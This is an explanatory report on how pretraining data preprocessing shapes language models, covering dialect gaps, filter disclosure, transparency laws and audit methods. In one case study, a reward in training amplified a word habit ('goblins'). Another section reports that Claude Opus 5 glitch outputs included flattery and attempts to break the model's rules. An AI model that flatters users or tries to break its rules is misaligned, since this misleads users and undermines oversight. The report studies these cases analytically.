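These results suggest that the gaps come from the learned weights. The character test changed how the models received the prompt but not their weights, and the accuracy gap remained. The loss gap was already present in the base models, so post-training didn't create it. The evidence is less complete for accuracy, because Yang measured it only in post-trained models.

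The results don't show that a filter was responsible, because the weights reflect the combined effect of every earlier choice. The models may have seen little African American English because a quality classifier or a blocklist removed it, or because the crawl already contained little. Both causes seem to have contributed in C4. The results don't fully rule out the tokenizer either, because splitting a prompt into characters can't undo the effects of training on subword tokens.

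Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments can't identify when the gap arises. A direct test would train models from several random seeds, with and without the pages that one filter removed, and measure the loss gap on paired texts. If the gap hardly changed, that filter would not be the main cause.

### A reward for goblins

Some quirks begin long after preprocessing. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward in later training.

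The first clue was that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT then offered. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A habit learned from the pretraining corpus should have been spread more evenly.

The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, which might have explained the pattern by itself. OpenAI therefore took replies to the same tasks during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the replies with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy prompt as in replies with it. OpenAI also found many replies that mentioned the creatures in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.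 It explains the habit as a feedback loop in which the reward encouraged it and later training on the model's own replies reinforced it.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it reports no experiment that made only one of these changes. The audit of the reward is still good evidence, because it compares replies to the same task. It doesn't explain why the model wrote about goblins in the first place, since a reward can only strengthen something a model already does occasionally. A search of the pretraining corpus would surely have found many goblins in fantasy fiction, and could easily have led investigators to blame the wrong stage.

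### Claude Opus 5 and "see the below"

The cause of Claude's behavior is less clear. Besides dashes, users triggered it with the unfinished message "see the below —". The forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* suggests that the model reverts to acting like a base model and completes what looks like half a prompt. In the replies, one reader thinks the model confuses the user's role with its own. Another suspects safety training, because many of the outputs involve delusions, flattery or attempts to break the model's rules. A third points out that people prefer to share disturbing outputs, so the published examples are a biased sample.

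Some users feared that Claude was revealing other people's conversations. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) considers that very unlikely, because the supposed user messages were full of Claude's favorite expressions and many contained details from Nicholls's own saved memory.

Austin also tested whether the text came from a hidden template in the software around the model. When a message contained a file header ending in "layout: post", the model's reply began with "_id", turning the user's last word into "post_id". A leaked template could not have matched the user's characters so closely, but software that failed to mark the end of the user's message could produce the same effect. That is unlikely to be a general fault, because in Austin's tests the model asked for clarification all 12 times an ordinary sentence broke off in the middle of a word.

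None of these tests connects the behavior to preprocessing. Every base model learns to continue text, however its developers prepared the corpus, so the open question is why post-training didn't override that tendency here. The corpus might contribute if, for instance, it contains many files that open with dashes and a header, but checking this would require access to the base model and its training data. Nicholls found no public comment from Anthropic, and the company doesn't appear to have explained the behavior since, though its documents for later models may contain an explanation.

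### Size, interactions and closed models

An effect measured in small models may shrink, grow or disappear in large ones. For example, Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the most harmful number of repeats was lower in larger models. Training models of a second size shows the direction of such a trend but not how far it continues. Small models may also lack the ability being tested. If neither version of the model can double a recipe, comparing their answers won't show whether NFKC had an effect, but comparing their loss on text with fractions still might.

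Preprocessing steps can also interact. For example, NFKC might do little harm unless the tokenizer also handles the fraction slash badly. To test this, a developer would train four versions, one for each combination of the two normalizations and two tokenizers. The standard error of the interaction is s √(4/n), so detecting an interaction as large as a single step's effect takes twice as many versions and twice as many seeds per version. If testing one step took 10 models, testing the interaction would take 40.

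Outsiders can't retrain a closed model and usually can't run its base version. They can still learn something from its replies, a published tokenizer or related weights. For example, the gpt-oss embeddings gave clues about which tokens OpenAI had trained on. The evidence may not last, so testers need to save raw replies with their dates and settings. By August 2, 2026, Nicholls could no longer reliably trigger the behavior in Opus 5.

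An outsider can also build the suspected step into an open pipeline and train models with and without it, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their biology filter. If the quirk appears only in the models trained with the step, the step can cause it. Outsiders can still only infer that it caused the quirk in the closed model until the developer runs the same comparison or publishes enough for others to run it.

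## What developers document and what an audit would check

An outsider who suspects that a preprocessing step affected a model's behavior has to start from what the developer has published about the step. That may be its name, its settings, the amount of text it removed or its measured effect on a model. "We removed duplicates" only names the step, while a setting such as a similarity threshold lets a reader work out which pages would count as copies. The amount of text removed shows the scale of the step, but determining its effect requires comparing models trained with and without it.

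### Four releases, step by step

The table compares what developers disclose about data in four releases: *Olmo 3*, the Tamil model Agaram 2.5B by Kumaresan and colleagues, the *Beam Model Technical Report* from the company Reflection, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Step | Olmo 3 | Agaram 2.5B | Beam | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Number of pages | OCR programs, and errors found by reading | Named as an in-house parser | Not mentioned |
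| Normalization | No separate count | NFC | No Unicode form given | Not mentioned |
| Language identification | English only, counted together with the rules | Mostly inherited from existing corpora | Two classifiers named, no thresholds | Not mentioned |
| Quality filters | Documents left | Rules, and errors found by reading | Tokens removed by subject, effect on loss | "Classification" |
| Safety filters | No separate count | None described | Named | Perhaps also "classification" |
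| Deduplication | Documents left after each stage | Documents before and after | Method and tokens removed, no threshold | Named |
| Tokenizer corpus | Vocabulary borrowed from OpenAI | A 930-million-character sample of the training corpus, with test results | Vocabulary size only | Not mentioned |

*Olmo 3* is the easiest to check, because Ai2 publishes the training data and anyone can search it for a damaged fraction. But Ai2 took the vocabulary from cl100k, a tokenizer that OpenAI trained on text it has never described, so outsiders can't inspect that step even for this release.

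Anthropic discloses more about collecting text than about processing it. It describes a crawler that follows websites' robots.txt instructions and avoids pages behind a login. It names only "deduplication and classification" as processing steps, and classification could mean sorting by quality, safety, language or all three.

OpenAI and Google have published similar lists. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 mentions filtering to improve quality and to reduce personal information and harmful content. Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering. Neither card gives the settings used or the amount of data removed.

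Reflection gives unusually full figures for web text. It sorted pages by subject before filtering them, because the usual rules discard a lot of technical writing. By its estimate, those rules would have removed 80–88% of the mathematical, scientific and programming web text in its final mixture, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. The shares in the last column follow from its published totals:

| Subject | Trillions of tokens before deduplication | After all filters | Share kept |
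|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.862 | 0.303 | 35% |
| Science and engineering | 6.913 | 2.291 | 33% |
| Code | 2.422 | 0.458 | 19% |
| Other English pages | 100.815 | 6.691 | 7% |

The table shows that code lost more than mathematics, but it omits non-English pages, which supplied 5% of the training tokens, and doesn't divide English by dialect or source. A reader therefore can't tell whether one language lost more than another.

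Reflection also compared quality classifiers by ranking the same English pages with each one and training models on each ranking. Models trained on the DCLM classifier's ranking needed an average of 1.35 times as much compute to reach the same loss on general web text as models trained on the ranking from Reflection's own classifier. This is good evidence for Reflection's classifier, but average loss can hide problems in narrow areas.

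Reflection gives only one detail about its tokenizer, a vocabulary size of 151,936. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have the same vocabulary size, so Reflection may have borrowed their tokenizer. This is easy to check because the weights are public, but the text used to build the vocabulary would still be unknown.

### Safety filters since 2025

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had published about filtering harmful text out of pretraining data. Several companies mentioned doing it, but none gave precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed, or how they judged whether it worked.

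The 2026 documents from Anthropic and Reflection fit the same pattern. Anthropic doesn't say what its classifiers look for. Reflection names only broad categories and says its future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that it had no separate filter for a subject such as virology. It gives no error rates for its safety filters, although it measured other filters carefully. Its detector for blank scanned pages, for example, has a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5%.

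Research papers give more detail about filtering than product documents do. In August 2025, Anthropic's researchers described an experiment in which they filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A test model's above-chance accuracy on harmful questions fell by 33%. O'Brien and colleagues published the code for their own filter and the share of documents it removed. Both studies show that a developer can report such figures, but neither documents a commercial model's filter.

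### Scores for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall since 2024 comes from a harder test. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. They also received reports from only seven companies, down from 14 for the previous edition, and gathered the information on the other six companies themselves. But some companies became less open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents late.

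Three of the 100 indicators concern data processing. They cover which methods a company uses, what each is for and how the company implements it. None covers how much text a method removed or how it changed the model. A separate indicator covers whether an outsider could replicate the data from the description, which would have to include most of the settings.

The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* lists data acquisition and data properties among the areas where companies score poorly. Data properties include the size of the corpus and its mix of languages. Even if a company publishes a removal rate, readers can't put it in context without those figures.

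Companies that release their weights aren't necessarily open about their data. On the transparency index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points overall, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. The index covers only companies, so it doesn't score Ai2, a nonprofit.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers give the size of the data in broad bands, list the main datasets, name the web domains that supplied the most text, and disclose whether they used customers' data or AI-written text. On processing, they need only describe in general terms how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. They can complete the template without giving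 an extraction rule, a language threshold or a deduplication setting.

Under the Act's timetable, this duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act also requires providers to keep a technical file, which isn't public but which the EU's AI Office can request. Under Annex XI, the file must describe how providers curated their data, with cleaning and filtering given as examples. This description comes closer to disclosing preprocessing settings than the public summary does. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

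California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics the summary must cover, including whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why. A company could probably satisfy that requirement with a sentence like "we removed duplicates and low-quality pages to improve performance", because the law requires a high-level summary and doesn't mention settings, amounts removed or effects. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users.

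The California law is in force, but xAI is challenging it in court. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block it, and an appeals court heard xAI's case on November 18. As of November 28, the court had published no decision. Its ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so the constitutional questions will remain open. LawAI warns that if a court accepted xAI's arguments, they would also call into question two broader AI transparency laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

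### Reasons for withholding details

Companies that publicly oppose disclosing their training data mainly argue that it would help competitors. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" and argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. According to Popular AI, California's lawyers reply that a general description satisfies the law and that xAI has yet to name any trade secret that complying would expose.

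Developers have a stronger argument for withholding their preprocessing tools than for withholding totals. A good parser or quality classifier takes months to build, and a rival with the code could use it at once. Knowing that a filter removed 68% of a pool would help a rival much less. Reflection roughly followed this distinction, publishing its removal rates by subject but withholding its parser and the prompts for its quality judges.

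Secrecy may also protect companies less than they hope. A conference report from Common Crawl (2026) describes LLMSurgeon, a method that uses only a model's outputs to estimate roughly how much of its pretraining text came from each kind of source. The method does not recover preprocessing settings.

Legal exposure is a more practical reason for developers to withhold details. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case over books, and any company that publishes its sources makes the next case easier to bring. Most preprocessing settings carry little of this risk. For example, a novelist couldn't use a deduplication threshold to find out whether a book was in the corpus. A rule that stripped copyright notices is an exception, because it might help the novelist's legal case.

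Publishing a filter can also help people get around it. Spammers who know which classifier scores their pages can write in the style it scores highly. The text that a safety filter removes is even more sensitive, because it is a collection of the material the developer wanted to keep from the model. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the dataset of filtered documents as a precaution. A developer can therefore describe a filter in detail without releasing the text it removed.

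Supporters of disclosure argue that nobody can assess a model properly without basic facts about its data. Researchers and two advocacy groups warn in a brief to a US appeals court that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination (test questions in the training text). The brief is summarized in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

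A filter's settings matter to anyone who reads a benchmark score, because they can affect contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. According to Common Crawl, the developers of Gaperon, an open English and French model, found that neural quality filters rank benchmark questions among the best web text. A strict filter therefore discards ordinary pages and keeps the leaked questions, which raises their share of the corpus. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Reflection has since published its rule for removing such text. It drops any training document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in any test item it checks against. Readers can therefore judge what the rule would miss, such as a paraphrased question.

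A developer could also show the details only to an auditor. That would address most of the concern about rivals and spammers, and the EU's technical file already works somewhat like this. It would reduce legal risk less, since a court can order a company to hand over an audit report. The public would also have to trust the auditor's conclusions, and other researchers couldn't build on the settings. A workable compromise would be to publish the steps, the amounts removed and the error rates, and to show the code, prompts and removed text only to the auditor.

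### Private checks that outsiders can't see

A short public account doesn't show that a company failed to check its data. Anthropic may log every threshold and read thousands of removed pages without mentioning this in a system card. Outsiders therefore lack the evidence to judge whether its preprocessing is careful.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes checks that could not have been detected from the finished weights. Before training began, Reflection wrote out its entire pretraining text in order and recorded the source document for every stretch of tokens. A separate program then checked the sources, the mixture proportions and the token counts.

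Full documentation doesn't guarantee good data either. Kumaresan and colleagues kept thorough records, but their first build passed its automatic checks even though the indentation of its Python code had been destroyed. Outside testing of finished models can also miss bad data. The firms that tested Beam before release looked for security weaknesses and harmful behavior, and a model trained on a badly filtered corpus can pass such tests.

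### An audit in seven checks

The rough cost estimates below assume $4 an hour for an H100 processor (about what Kumaresan and colleagues paid), $30 an hour for a reader, and $20 a month to store a terabyte.

| Check | What it catches | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned code, settings and data | Steps nobody can repeat, and normalization that differs between training and use | Up to $2,000 a month in storage for a corpus of Beam's size |
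| A test page | Broken fractions, accents, joiners, tables and line breaks | An afternoon to write, seconds to run |
| Counts by step, language and subject | A filter that falls much harder on one group | Very little, if the pipeline already computes the labels |
| Reading removed text | Good text that a filter rejects | $100 for each filter and language |
| Parsing code | Lost indentation and line breaks | Minutes |
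| Scanning for under-trained tokens | Vocabulary that doesn't match the corpus | About a day on one machine at Beam's size |
| An ablation | Whether a disputed step causes an effect | Tens of thousands of dollars |

The developer should save the exact version of the code, every threshold and the version of each outside tool with the corpus they produced, because a library update can change a tokenizer even if no one edits the pipeline. Keeping the tokenized text as well lets an investigator search the text the model was trained on. At four bytes per token, Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens would fill about 95 terabytes.

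The test page is a document the developer writes to expose errors in the pipeline. The cawl recipe would be a good start, with its 1½ kg of lamb, ingredient list and lines of Welsh. The developer could add 10⁵, a decomposed é, a Marathi word with a joiner, a small table and a nested Python function. The auditor runs the page through each step and compares the output with the input. This finds deterministic damage quickly but can't show how often a filter wrongly keeps or removes real pages.

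### Counting what each step removes

Totals can hide uneven losses, as they did when C4's blocklist removed text in African American English at a higher rate than text in other dialects. The pipeline should therefore log the number of documents and tokens left after every step, broken down by language and subject. For categories the pipeline doesn't label, such as dialect, an auditor can usually estimate the shares from a sample. A sample of 10,000 documents is enough to estimate a 1% share to within about 0.2 percentage points.

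An average quality score is a poor replacement for these counts. Reflection rated its filters by how much quality they gained for the text they gave up:

efficiency = (average quality after − average quality before) / share of tokens removed

Suppose a pool of text has an average quality score of 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a rule removes 20% of the tokens, which average 1.2. The remaining text averages 2.2. The rule's efficiency is the gain in average quality divided by the fraction of tokens removed, or 0.2 / 0.2 = 1. Removing text at random has an efficiency of zero on average. However, the quality scores came from a language model, and if that model scores dialect too low, a rule that deletes dialect will look efficient. Counting the removed text by group would reveal this problem.

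### Reading the rejects

Reading removed text has the best record of any check for finding unexpected faults. Kumaresan and colleagues discovered that a rule requiring a minimum share of Tamil characters had removed 1,462 scanned works, mostly illustrated books, even though more than a third of the works contained over 50,000 Tamil characters each. They also read their largest groups of near copies and found that the deduplication program had chained together 259,644 documents because news sites shared the same boilerplate, although many of the articles were unrelated. They then changed the rule for large groups so that the program dropped a document only if it directly matched a better copy.

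Showing that a filter is faulty can take fewer documents than showing that it is safe. Two readers found usable Tamil in 37 of 41 passages that one rule had rejected. If those passages were a random sample, the true share was probably between 77% and 96%, so nobody needed to read more before fixing the rule. But if a reader finds no mistakes in 100 rejected documents, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Reflection's rules removed about 32 trillion tokens of general English text, and 3% of that is nearly a trillion tokens, almost as much as all of Beam's training text in other languages.

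Reviewing 100 documents at two minutes each takes a little over three hours. Repeating this for each of ten filters in 20 languages would take more than 600 hours, so an auditor should start with the filters that remove the most and the languages that lose the most.

Rare errors call for a different sample, because if one page in a thousand is broken, 1,000 random pages will contain only about one broken page. When Reflection tested its detector for scanned pages whose text degenerates into repetition, it sampled more of the pages at risk and weighted each page by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose 1% of pages look risky, and an auditor reads 500 of those and 500 of the rest. If 40 of the risky pages (8%) and none of the others are broken, the estimated share of broken pages in the whole corpus is 8% of 1%, or 0.08%.

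The auditor should also read text that passed. Kumaresan and colleagues checked 60 passages they had added from scanned books and found 37 unusable. They also dropped a corpus after finding, in another sample, that placeholders had replaced all its numbers and English words.

Language models can check far more text than people can, but they don't catch every fault. A coding agent reviewed the packed Tamil corpus four times and each time found faults that the automatic checks had missed. But when the team was preparing question-and-answer data, a language model gave a score of 0.97 to an example built on a garbled passage in which 236 of 242 consonants were the same letter. It scored the example highly because the answer copied the passage faithfully. An agent is useful for flagging possible faults, but a person who reads the language should confirm them.

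### Parsing, scanning and retraining

For the parse test, an auditor should compare the pass rates of the same source files before and after preprocessing, because some files will fail to parse even in their original form. The same approach works for structured data such as JSON, but it won't detect a changed number, because the file still parses.

The token scan takes longer because it counts how often each vocabulary entry appears in the whole final corpus. A machine that reads one gigabyte per second would take about 26 hours to read 95 terabytes.

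Ablations are expensive, so a developer should reserve them for steps that people dispute. Kumaresan and colleagues paid about $4,765 to train 2.53 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. Compute grows with the product of parameters and tokens, so at the same rate a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens would cost about $1,100. Training two versions with twelve random seeds each would cost about $27,000. That is a large sum for a volunteer project, but the runs would use only about 0.1% as much compute as Beam's pretraining. Repeating the comparison with half the parameters and half the tokens would add about $7,000. Going much smaller is risky, because Reflection got little useful signal from models with fewer than half a billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token.

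The small runs also have to repeat their text as often as the full run will. Otherwise, a strict filter will look harmless because the trial never runs out of good pages. Reflection handles this by shrinking the supply of text in proportion to the training. Suppose the full run will read a 100-billion-token source twice. A trial at one-hundredth of the scale will read 2 billion tokens from that source, so the developer should give it only 1 billion to draw on. Any harm from filtering too strictly can then show up in the results.
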